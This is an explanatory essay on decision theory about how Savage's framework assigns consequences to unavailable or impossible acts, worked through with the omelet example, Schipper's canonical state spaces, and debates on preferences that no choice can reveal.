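# How decision theory assigns consequences to acts that cannot be performed

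## Acts, states, consequences and four ways an act can be unavailable

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose among acts whose results are uncertain. Its central rule is to multiply the value of each possible result of an act by its probability, add up the products and choose the act with the highest total. To apply the rule, someone has to say what each act would lead to. Decision theorists do this for the acts available to the agent, but also for acts that nobody could perform and acts that the agent is certain not to perform. They disagree about which consequences to assign to such acts, and about whether it makes sense to assign them any.

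### The omelet problem

Much of decision theory's vocabulary comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. In his best-known example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs already broken into a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten and will go to waste if it isn't used. The cook can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away without inspecting it.

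These three are actions, which are things an agent might do, described in ordinary words. The result of each depends on the egg. A state describes everything outside the agent's control that determines what each action would lead to. The omelet problem has two states, "good" and "rotten". A consequence is what the agent ends up with, described in as much detail as the agent cares about, so a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash is a different consequence from a six-egg omelet without one.

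Savage saw no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequence in every state, so he defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Any such function counts as an act, even if no action corresponds to it. We will call these functions Savage acts to distinguish them from actions. *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2013) starts instead from a set of actions, a set of states and a rule that gives the consequence of each action in each state. Every action then induces a Savage act, but a Savage act need not correspond to any action. The omelet problem has six consequences and two states, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 Savage acts, but the cook has only three actions.

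An option is an action open to the agent in the decision at hand. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, adds that the agent must be as capable of forgoing it as of performing it. "Capable" is hard to make precise. Schwarz, in *What are our options?*, quotes a 1981 definition by the philosopher David Lewis, on which an agent's options are, roughly, the most specific propositions that the agent can make true at will. Schwarz objects that someone who can raise a hand can also, by raising it, make it true that the hand goes up and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon. This conjunction is more specific than the proposition that the hand goes up, so Lewis's definition would exclude simply raising the hand from the agent's options.

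To rank the three options the cook needs a probability for each state and a utility, a number for how desirable something is, for each consequence. The expected utility of a Savage act *f* is

U(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over all states *s*, P(*s*) is the probability of the state and u(*f*(*s*)) is the utility of the consequence that *f* gives in it. As Levi (1992), in *Feasibility*, describes the division of labour, states are the objects of probability judgments, consequences of utility judgments and acts of expected utility judgments. Savage put no numbers in his table. Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.9 and the utilities are as follows.

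| Action | Egg good (0.9) | Egg rotten (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet: 10 | No omelet, five good eggs lost: 0 | 9.0 |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 9.5 | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, good egg wasted: 7.5 | Five-egg omelet: 8 | 7.55 |

Using the saucer has the highest expected utility, 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 9.3. This depends on how likely the cook thinks it is that the egg is good. If the probability is above 0.9375, the bowl is better than the saucer, and if it is below 0.2, throwing the egg away is best.

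### Four kinds of unavailability

That leaves 33 Savage acts that match no option on the cook's menu, and some of them score better than the saucer. One gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet, with nothing to wash, if it is rotten. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, but to carry it out the cook would have to know the state of the egg without looking. Another gives a six-egg omelet in both states and scores 10. The cook could not carry out that act even knowing the state of the egg, because a good six-egg omelet cannot be made with a rotten egg.

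The second of these acts contradicts one of the states. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, note that it would require a miracle and give a more everyday case. A traveller chooses the plane over the train and finds the flight cancelled. "Arrived by plane" is a possible consequence only in the state where the flight leaves. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, calls a Savage act incoherent if it assigns some state a consequence that no action could produce there. In his example, there are two actions, owning a firm and not owning it, and two consequences, $100 and $0. If a state must specify what each action would yield, there are four states and so 2⁴ = 16 Savage acts, of which only 4 are coherent. One of the other 12 pays $100 in every state, including the one where both actions yield $0. In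 the omelet example, three consequences are possible in each state, so 9 acts are coherent and 27 are incoherent.

The definition of an incoherent act already stipulates what happens, so someone evaluating the act has nothing to predict. They do need a utility for a consequence in a state where it cannot occur. Savage's formula uses the same utility the consequence has in a state where it can occur. For example, if a six-egg omelet has a utility of 10 when the egg is good, it also has a utility of 10 when the egg is rotten. It is disputed whether anyone can have a meaningful preference that involves such an omelet.

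An act can also be coherent but unavailable because the agent lacks the ability or knowledge to perform it. The act worth 9.8 is one example. *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence* (Pollock 2002) uses another against the ordinary reading of expected utility. A man is choosing between seeing a film and staying home with a book. He can reach the cinema only by bus, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. The expected value of going to the film is an average over what would happen if he went, so the strike does not affect it. Suppose the film is worth 10, the book 7 and a wasted evening at the bus stop 2. Going to the film is then worth more than the book, at 10, but setting out for the film is worth less, at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The evaluator needs the probability that the attempt succeeds and the consequence of failing, and the value of the completed action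 includes neither.

The same problem arises when an agent can do something but does not know that he can. In *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz imagines Bob, who correctly suspects that the button in front of him is a light switch. Bob can turn on the light by pressing it, but because he is unsure, he ought to consider what pressing it would do if the button had some other function. Schwarz therefore argues that turning on the light by pressing the button should not count as one of Bob's options. Savage handled this sort of doubt by enlarging the set of states. A cook who does not know whether an egg is rotten, or whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, faces four states, one for each combination of answers. Bradley doubts that this always works, partly because an agent may be unable to think of every contingency that affects whether an act succeeds.

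An agent may also be able to perform an act but be certain not to. A cook who is certain to break the egg into a saucer could still throw it away. Savage's formula gives throwing it away a value of 7.55 whatever the cook expects to do, because it assigns probabilities only to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts it as a defect that agents in Savage's framework have no degrees of belief about what they will do. Some theories allow such beliefs and evaluate an act by supposing it true and updating on it. In these theories, the probability of a consequence *c* given an act *a* is P(*c* and *a*) / P(*a*), which is undefined if the agent is certain not to do *a*, because the denominator is zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent knows its own behaviour well enough to be sure which bill it will take, it has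 no defined value for taking the other.

Giving an act a very small probability instead of zero makes its conditional value defined but not useful. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike it. If it takes the best act, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset. The conditional value therefore reflects the damage and doesn't measure the value of the act itself. The evaluator needs a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if the agent did otherwise, that doesn't depend on the agent's forecast of its own behavior.

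Other actions are ruled out by the laws of nature, the past or logic. The cook cannot fetch another egg faster than light, cannot have bought fresher eggs last week, and cannot share six whole eggs equally among four guests. These actions are impossible in every state, whereas the six-egg omelet goes wrong only in the state where the egg is rotten. To say what would follow from an impossible action, the evaluator must decide which truths to give up. Supposing that the cook bought fresher eggs last week means deciding whether the cook also went to a different shop and what happened to the money spent on the old eggs. Supposing that the cook fetched an egg faster than light means deciding which physical laws still hold. There is no consistent situation in which four guests share six whole eggs equally, so the evaluator has none to describe.

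An agent may also not know what logic excludes. Logic rules out a win on nine of the ten possible bets on the ten-thousandth digit of π, but someone who has not done the calculation cannot say which nine. Savage listed the decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be uncertain about, and remarked that a person could in principle settle any such question by thinking hard enough. As Gaifman and Liu note, he kept the problem out of his theory by assuming an idealised person with unlimited powers of deduction.

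### Why a theory of choice looks beyond the menu

Theorists use unavailable acts for purposes other than choice, though it would be simpler to leave them all out. An agent chooses from a menu, and an act that is not on it cannot be the right choice.

The oldest use is measurement. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who proposed a theory of this type in 1926, held that saying how strongly someone should believe something tells us little unless we know what a belief of that strength is. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* quotes his conclusion that a theory of partial belief needs a psychological method of measuring it. Savage distrusted answers to direct questions, so he wanted to measure belief from choices. Choices between bets provide this measurement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person who would rather have a prize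 depend on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely, provided the prize is equally welcome however the coin lands.

In the cook's case, the prize can be a six-egg omelet and the alternative no omelet. The bet on "good" then pays a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten, which is the same as breaking the egg into the bowl. The bet on "rotten" pays a six-egg omelet if the egg is rotten. With the numbers above, the bets score 9.0 and 1.0, so the cook's preference reveals the right belief, but the bet on "rotten" is an incoherent act. The experimenter could avoid it here by offering money. Savage's general method cannot avoid such acts, because his theorem needs preferences over every function from states to consequences to recover an agent's probabilities and utilities. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives an extreme example, in which the agent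 has to rank the act of controlling, by a coin flip, whether a nuclear attack takes place.

Desires need the same treatment. In the standard method of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a utility of 9.5 for a six-egg omelet with a saucer to wash means that the cook is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a 95% chance of the omelet without a saucer to wash and a 5% chance of no omelet. The lottery is not among the cook's options, but someone could set it up, so it is a much less troubling device than an omelet made from a rotten egg.

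Decision theory also uses the consequences of unperformed acts to compare options. The case for picking the saucer depends on what the two options not chosen would have led to. Acts outside the menu can enter the comparison as well. The cook cannot perform the act that requires knowing the state of the egg, but it scores 9.8 against the saucer's 9.3. The difference of 0.5 is the most utility the cook should give up for a reliable report that would make the act possible by revealing the egg's state before it is broken.

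Judgments of harm and impact depend on a reference point, and changing it can change the verdict. Suppose the cook breaks a rotten egg into the bowl and ruins breakfast. The loss is 8 compared with throwing the egg away, and 7.5 compared with breaking it into a saucer first. It is 10 compared with a six-egg omelet, but no action could have produced one from that egg, and it would be odd to blame the cook for the difference. Penalties that discourage AI systems from causing side effects raise the same issue when they are measured against "doing nothing", which may not have been an option for the system.

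## Why Savage's theory needs acts that nobody can perform

An observer would learn little about the cook's beliefs by watching the cook choose among the three available actions. With the utilities given earlier, the cook ranks the saucer above the bowl, and the bowl above throwing the egg away, whenever the probability that the egg is good lies between about 0.762 and 0.9375. Further choices among those three actions cannot narrow this range, and an observer who did not know the utilities would learn even less. Gaifman and Liu point out that preferences over a finite table of this kind constrain the probabilities and utilities but usually do not determine them.

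Savage wanted an agent's preferences to determine both her probabilities and her utilities. His representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem requires the agent to rank every Savage act, a requirement that the philosopher John Broome named the rectangular field assumption. The name suits a diagram in which Savage put states along the horizontal axis and consequences along the vertical axis, and drew each act as a graph across the rectangle. The agent must be able to rank every graph that could be drawn there.

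Savage built the rectangular field assumption into his account of what the agent has preferences over, rather than including it in his numbered axioms, P1 to P7. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, makes it an axiom, "P0", because it is important to the theorem.

### Probabilities from bets

Savage illustrated his way of measuring belief with two eggs, one brown and one white. An experimenter asks a person to pick one and offers a dollar if that egg is good. A person who picks the brown egg thinks it is more likely than the white one to be good. The experimenter also promises to exchange both eggs for good ones in any case. Without that promise, the dollar would come with a good breakfast in some states and a bad one in others, and that could influence the person's choice.

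The general definition uses two events, E and F, which are sets of states, and two consequences, one better than the other. A bet on either event gives the better consequence if that event occurs and the worse one otherwise. E is at least as probable as F for this agent if the agent likes the bet on E at least as much as the bet on F.

Comparisons like these determine numerical probabilities once there are enough events to compare. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and the cook regards all 1,024 possible sequences as equally likely. Suppose also that the cook would rather stake a prize on the egg being good than on any set of 921 sequences, but would prefer a set of 922 to the egg. The cook's probability that the egg is good then lies between 921/1,024 and 922/1,024, or between 0.8994 and 0.9004. More tosses narrow the range. Savage's sixth axiom guarantees that the agent can always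 divide the states finely enough to keep narrowing it, so the theory needs infinitely many states. The omelet problem fits the theorem only if each state describes the egg together with something like an endless series of coin tosses.

Gaifman and Liu observe that this stage of the proof uses only two consequences. This is harmless if both can occur in every state. Getting a dollar and not getting one meet that condition well enough. The condition fails if the two consequences are a six-egg omelet and no omelet.

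### Utilities from gambles over constant acts

Savage then had to measure how much the agent wants each consequence. Preferences hold between acts, so he used constant acts to stand for consequences. In his definition, the cook prefers a six-egg omelet to a five-egg omelet if the cook prefers the Savage act that gives a six-egg omelet in every state to the one that gives a five-egg omelet in every state. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains that constant acts are used to recover the agent's preferences among consequences, while acts with two possible consequences are used to recover the agent's beliefs about the states.

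To turn the order into numbers, Savage adapted von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of comparing a certain consequence with a lottery, such as a 95% chance of a six-egg omelet without a saucer to wash. They took the lottery's chances as given, but Savage started with only states, so his lottery has to be a function from states to consequences. It might give the omelet if a series of coin tosses falls within a set of sequences with probability 0.95. But each state also describes the egg, so the lottery gives a good six-egg omelet in most of the states where the sixth egg is rotten. The constant act it is compared with gives one in all of those states.

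Savage's method needs a constant act for every consequence whose utility it measures. Gaifman and Liu call this the constant act assumption. They note that Savage never states it, though his discussion clearly implies it and his proof relies on it. The omelet problem requires six constant acts, all of them incoherent, because each of the six consequences can occur in only one condition of the egg. One of these acts yields a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu concede that a cook can imagine such a miracle, but the theory also requires the cook to weigh it alongside ordinary results and give it a utility.

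Savage assumed that the agent can rank not only constant acts but also any act that combines two others, with the consequences of one within some event and the consequences of the other outside it. Repeatedly combining acts, starting with a constant act for every consequence, produces every act that has finitely many consequences. Economists call these simple acts. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) confirms that if some simple acts are missing, Savage's strategy of proof is not feasible, and utilities can no longer be read off constant acts. Later proofs need only two constant acts, though this has drawbacks.

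### Three axioms that apply to impossible acts

Savage's axioms apply to everything the agent ranks, so some of them constrain preferences between acts that nobody could perform. The best known of these is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and he would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. In the formal version, which does not involve knowledge, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, replacing those consequences with any other shared consequences must not change the agent's preference between the acts.

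The cook prefers breaking the egg into the bowl to a Savage act that differs only in leaving a saucer to wash if the egg is good. The expected utilities are 9.0 and 8.55. If "six-egg omelet" replaces "no omelet" in the rotten state of both acts, the sure-thing principle requires the cook to keep the same preference, and the cook does, by 10 to 9.55. But nobody can perform either altered act, because each would make a good six-egg omelet with a rotten egg.

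State neutrality, Savage's P3, requires an agent who prefers one consequence to another to keep that preference given any event the agent considers possible. A cook who prefers a six-egg omelet to a five-egg omelet must therefore still prefer it given that the sixth egg is rotten. Savage defines this conditional preference by comparing two acts that have the same consequences whenever the egg is good. One of these acts gives a six-egg omelet when the egg is rotten, so it is incoherent.

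Axiom P4 requires an agent to prefer staking a prize on the same event whatever the prize is. Without it, the definition of "more probable" could give different answers for different prizes. A cook who would rather stake a six-egg omelet on the sixth egg being good than on its being rotten must have the same preference when the prize is a five-egg omelet with nothing wasted. But nobody can perform an act that yields this prize when the sixth egg is good, because a five-egg omelet would then waste that egg.

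State neutrality cannot replace P4 because, as Bradley explains, it fixes only the order of consequences in each state, not how far apart they are. Suppose a man always prefers $100 to nothing but values it ten times as much if he falls ill, and he thinks the probability of illness is 0.2. If the money is worth 1 to him when he is well, a bet that pays $100 if he falls ill is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and a bet that pays $100 if he stays well is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. He prefers the bet on illness, so Savage's definition would wrongly count illness as the more probable event. If the prize were something he valued equally in sickness and health, he would prefer the bet on health, and this switch would violate P4.

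### Why more detailed consequences make more acts contradictory

Savage saw that state neutrality fails for consequences in the everyday sense. In his example, a person is about to go on a picnic and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. Suppose the consequences are owning the suit and owning the racket. Buying either one is then a constant act, because the person will own it wherever the picnic takes place. The person prefers the suit but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic will not be near water, which contradicts state neutrality.

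Savage replied that owning things is the wrong sort of consequence. The relevant consequences are more like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach and fiddling with a new racket while the friends swim. Learning where the picnic will be should not change which of these the person prefers, since each description already includes what matters about the place. This preserves state neutrality, but the theory now needs a constant act that gives the person the refreshing swim wherever the picnic is, even if there is no water nearby.

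The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an internal tension in Savage's framework and gives a simpler case. Someone is deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend, and lemonade is better in hot weather than in cold. The desirability of "I drink lemonade this weekend" then depends on the state, so the consequence has to include the weather, as in "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". The rectangular field assumption implies that some act has that consequence when the weather is cold.

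The share of Savage acts that are coherent falls quickly as the consequences describe more of the state. With two states, hot and cold, and two consequences, lemonade and cocoa, there are 2² = 4 acts, all of them coherent. If the consequences also mention the weather, there are four consequences and 4² = 16 acts, of which 4, or a quarter, are coherent. If the states and consequences also include whether a visiting friend loves lemonade or cocoa, there are four states, eight consequences and 8⁴ = 4,096 acts. There are still only two drinks to choose from in each state, so 2⁴ = 16 acts are coherent, or one in 256.

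Bradley takes up the same objection, which Robert Aumann had put to Savage in a letter in 1971, and applies it to money. Someone may prefer £100 to a case of wine but prefer the wine if inflation is high. Rewriting the consequence as "£100 when inflation is low" restores state neutrality but creates acts that pay £100-when-inflation-is-low while inflation is high. Life insurance is a harder case. Its benefit is naturally described as "paid and dead", which cannot happen in any state where the policyholder is alive. Even if the policyholder can prefer "paid and alive" to "paid and dead", state neutrality requires the same preference given that the policyholder is dead, and Bradley sees no reason why rationality should require that. He concludes that state neutrality is better understood as a rule for describing consequences than as a requirement on rational preference. Under this rule, a description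 must include everything about the state that affects the consequence's value. A consequence described in that much detail will not be possible in every state, so following the rule undermines the rectangular field assumption.

The sure-thing principle gives another reason to describe consequences in more detail. In a problem due to the French economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the option with the $2,500 prize in the second. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because the choices differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each choice those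 tickets pay the same under both options.

A common defence of these people is that winning nothing feels worse to someone who has taken an avoidable risk. If so, the gamble in the first choice can lead to "nothing, after a risk I could have avoided", which is a different consequence from "nothing". The two choices then no longer differ only in their shared part, and the violation disappears. But the constant act assumption now requires an act that gives "nothing, after a risk I could have avoided" on every ticket, which nobody can perform, because an act that always pays nothing involves no risk.

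### Counting acts in the canonical state space

Schipper argues that these contradictions arise even when the consequences are sums of money, although $100 can arrive in almost any weather. His argument requires that each state determine what every action would lead to, which is what decision theory uses states for. Decision theorists usually label states with something like the colour of a ball, or treat them as abstract points, and leave out what each action yields in them. To include this, Schipper takes a list of actions and a list of consequences and creates one state for each way of assigning a consequence to every action. The result is the canonical state space, an idea that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in the 1970s and attributed to Richard Jeffrey.

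In Schipper's example of owning or not owning a firm, the canonical state space consists of these four states.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own the firm | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

An act is incoherent if it gives $0 in state 1, where both actions yield $100, or $100 in state 4, where both yield $0. Either amount is possible in states 2 and 3, because one action yields $100 and the other $0. The 16 Savage acts divide as follows.

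| In state 1 | In state 4 | Number of acts | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | 4 | Yes |
| $100 | $100 | 4 | No, state 4 is contradicted |
| $0 | $0 | 4 | No, state 1 is contradicted |
| $0 | $100 | 4 | No, both are contradicted |

Two of the four coherent acts are the actions themselves. The third gives $100 in every state except state 4, and Schipper suggests thinking of it as a contract that makes the person the owner in states 1 and 2 but not in states 3 and 4. The last gives $100 only in state 1, as if the person always ended up on the worse side of the deal. If an experimenter could offer all four acts, the person's choices could reveal how they compare six pairs of acts, but Savage's theory needs a ranking that covers all 120 pairs of the 16 acts.

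Both constant acts are incoherent, because the one that always gives $100 contradicts state 4 and the one that always gives $0 contradicts state 1. In any canonical state space with at least two consequences, for each consequence there is a state in which every action leads to something else, and the constant act for that consequence contradicts that state. The constant acts that Savage used to measure utility are therefore all impossible.

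The number of states is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of actions. The number of Savage acts is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of states. With three actions and three consequences, there are 3³ = 27 states and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 acts. About one in 40,000 of these acts is coherent, and only three of the total are actions.

Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, start with a smaller problem that has three feasible acts and four consequences. Each feasible act can lead to only two of the consequences, so there are 2³ = 8 states and 4⁸ = 65,536 acts. They call 65,533 of these acts "only conceivable". Counting state by state gives 1,296 coherent acts, or about 2% of the total.

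Adding an action that could produce the missing consequence does not solve the problem. An experimenter might promise to pay $100 in state 4. That promise is a new action, so each state must now include what it would lead to, and in some states the experimenter breaks it. The new state space is larger and has incoherent acts of its own.

Schmeidler and Wakker allow the agent to delete states that are certain not to occur, which can remove many contradictions. Schipper shows that deleting states can also mislead whoever is studying the agent. His example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on green, but would rather bet it on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". With three states, one per colour, no set of probabilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. But suppose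 a person thinks there are 30 balls of each colour and suspects that there is one further ball, on which the two popular bets pay and the other two do not. The bet on red is then worth about $34 and the bet on green about $33, while "green or blue" is worth about $67 and "red or blue" about $66. The person is therefore maximising expected utility over four states, but the experimenter had deleted the one in which the further ball is drawn.

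### Conceivable acts and what the theorem justifies

With the larger state space, a person has to rank acts that are not available, even where no act contradicts a state. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, compare the urn just described with another of Ellsberg's experiments. The single urn has three states and two prizes, which makes eight acts, and a person can easily imagine and rank them all. The other experiment has two urns, one with 50 black and 50 red balls and one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture. The person chooses an urn and a colour, so four bets are available. To apply Savage's theory, states must be constructed that give the colour of a ball from each urn, which makes four states and 16 conceivable acts.

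All 16 are coherent, because in every state some bets win and others lose. But one of them pays if the two urns would yield balls of different colours, and the person will draw from only one urn, so nobody will ever find out whether that bet would have paid. The sure-thing principle still relies on this event. Someone who prefers either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one violates the principle only because the bets "black from the known urn" and "red from the unknown urn" have the same result when the colours differ. Swapping wins and losses in those states turns the two bets into "black from the unknown urn" and "red from the known urn", respectively, and the person's preference reverses.

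Gilboa and colleagues think the same is true of most serious decisions. A president who rescues a failing bank will never learn what would have happened without the rescue, yet each state has to describe what happens with and without it. They conclude that Savage's axioms are persuasive when the state space is small and given by the problem, and much less persuasive when a theorist has constructed it to include everything that might matter. They argue that violating the axioms on a constructed space may be more rational than making up probabilities to obey them.

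*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends the large set of acts by arguing that adding hypothetical acts does not force the agent to change any preference among the original ones. That is true, but the cook's ranking of the bowl, the saucer and throwing the egg away can be extended to all the other acts in many ways, including one for every probability between 0.762 and 0.9375. The extension the cook adopts settles the probability, so most of the information that Savage's theorem extracts comes from preferences over acts that the cook will never face.

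Schmeidler and Wakker have a better defence, which is that nobody needs to carry out the ranking. They describe a market vendor deciding whether to order 50 portions of ice cream at $1 each, to sell at $2. In good weather the local schoolchildren come to the market and the vendor makes $50. In bad weather nobody buys and the vendor loses $50. The vendor can simply estimate the probability *p* of good weather and the three utilities, and order if

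*p* · u($50) + (1 − *p*) · u(−$50) > u($0).

This calculation includes no impossible acts. But the theorem justifies the formula only if the vendor could in principle rank all nine conceivable acts in line with the axioms, and five of them are incoherent. The justification therefore depends on whether the vendor can sensibly rank an act that earns $50 from ice cream on a day when no children come to the market.

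## Whether a rational agent can rank impossible acts

Many economists would say that the vendor has no preference about such an act. They hold that preferring one act to another means being disposed to choose it when both are available, a view called revealed preference. Nobody can offer the vendor $50 from selling ice cream to children who don't come to the market, so the vendor has no disposition to choose or refuse it. The same is true of every agent and every incoherent act. Savage's axioms would then not constrain any preference involving an incoherent act, and his theorem would lack most of the preferences it relies on.

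This argument's premises are that a preference is a disposition to choose and that nobody can offer an incoherent act. Both are open to challenge, but rejecting them does not give Savage everything he wanted.

### The letters of 1971

In a letter to Savage of 8 January 1971, the economist Robert Aumann objected that Savage's definition of an act allows nonsense such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise" (quoted in Schipper). Aumann also sketched the case of a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, retells it with a Mr. Smith, a surgeon who knows the procedure. The operation will either cure Mrs. Smith or kill her, and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. But money might matter more or less to Mr. Smith if his wife died, so his bets reflect how much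 he values money in each outcome as well as how likely he thinks the operation is to succeed.

Savage replied on 27 January. According to Baccelli, he dealt with the husband as he had dealt with the picnic, by describing the consequences in more detail. Mr. Smith wins either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", and these can have different utilities. The drawback is that there is then a constant act that gives "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails.

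Savage was willing to accept the difficulties that impossible acts raise. Schipper quotes him as regarding the sunshine act "as fanciful but not as nonsense", and as able to contemplate that "the lady dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband". He did not think the matter closed, but was "prepared to live with" the difficulties "until something better comes along".

His reply is reasonable for acts that require a miracle. Mr. Smith can imagine his wife coming back from the dead, and he knows that he would prefer this to losing her. Savage's formula also assumes that he would value it exactly as much as an ordinary recovery, which is less clear. The reply doesn't cover self-contradictory acts. In the Allais problem, one constant act gives "nothing, after a risk I could have avoided" on every ticket, and no miracle could turn a certain loss into a risk. Schipper's canonical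 states raise a similar difficulty. State 4 is defined as the state in which every action yields $0, so a miracle that produced $100 would put the agent in some other state.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

Savage's reply makes sense only if Mr. Smith can have preferences about things that nobody could offer him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the economists' account of preference with one that treats preferences as judgements about which option is better. Mr. Smith can make such a judgement about a miracle. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, give the less dramatic example of a football fan who compares watching a match in the stadium in the rain with watching it on television while the sun shines outside. They admit that an actual choice between the two is hard to imagine, since the fan does not control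 the weather, but they find the comparison conceivable. They add that critics had made the same complaint about Savage's constant acts.

This account of preference makes it harder to assume that the agent can rank everything. If preferences are dispositions to choose, anyone who has to choose will reveal a ranking of the options, but a person who makes judgements may have no view on some pairs. The encyclopedia's example is whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. The theorem requires a complete ranking of all 36 Savage acts, but the cook may likewise have opinions about only a few miraculous omelets.

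The philosopher John Broome gave a further reason to accept preferences that no choice could reveal, in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He argued that even simple rules of consistency depend on them. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a circle and so violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Maurice replies that staying at home looks cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore distinguishes two ways of staying at home, and ranks his options like this, from best to worst:

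1. staying at home instead of visiting Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying at home instead of going mountaineering

Maurice's preferences are no longer circular, but he now prefers one way of staying at home to the other. Nobody could offer him a choice between the two, because they differ only in what else was on offer. Broome pointed out that anyone can escape any circle by drawing distinctions like this. Unless rationality also limits preferences that choices cannot reveal, transitivity does not limit the ones they can. One remedy is to require Maurice to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home unless the difference between them justifies a preference. If it doesn't, he must be indifferent, and his preferences are circular again.

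Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find a similar emptiness in an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest would accept an invitation to tea, but stays away on learning that the host is also offering cocaine. This breaks the rule that an option chosen from a larger menu should also be chosen from a smaller menu that contains it. One can rescue the rule by treating tea with a host who offers only tea as a different option from tea with a host who also offers cocaine. But then the smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one, so the rule has nothing to apply to.

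The philosopher James Dreier defended Maurice with a less demanding test than Broome's. On this view, Maurice is rational if he would prefer staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering. Nobody can offer him this choice either, because if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, he would be staying at home in the way that looks cowardly. Dreier treats the comparison as a thought experiment that can still justify Maurice's actual choices.

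Mamou thinks that the imagined comparisons in Dreier's test may be evidence that a person is rational but do not establish it. Mauricette has the same circle of preferences as Maurice, for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Rome makes her homesick if she knows that she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but she has no reason to pass Dreier's test. Someone else might pass it for reasons unrelated to the circle. Mamou also argues, against Broome, that decision theory assumes that a problem's description captures what matters to the agent, and that a separate theory should explain which descriptions do.

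Despite Mamou's criticism, people may have preferences that no choice could reveal. Mauricette's preferences are consistent only if she ranks visiting Rome instead of the mountains above visiting Rome instead of staying at home, and nobody could offer her a choice between the two. So the economists' premise is too narrow, at least for anyone who defends Maurice or Mauricette by redescribing their options. Savage used the same kind of redescription for the picnic and for Mr. Smith.

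But he also wanted to avoid direct questions, and asking is the obvious way to learn about these preferences if they are judgements that no choice could reveal. Schipper thinks the profession's quiet acceptance of incoherent acts suggests that decision theory relies less on revealed preference than its practitioners often claim.

### Contracts with contradictory terms

Schipper also questions whether incoherent acts are impossible to offer. People sign contracts that contain contradictions, which may be one reason some contract disputes end up in court. If a contract promises something that cannot happen in some circumstances, a person who chooses it over another contract has arguably chosen an incoherent act.

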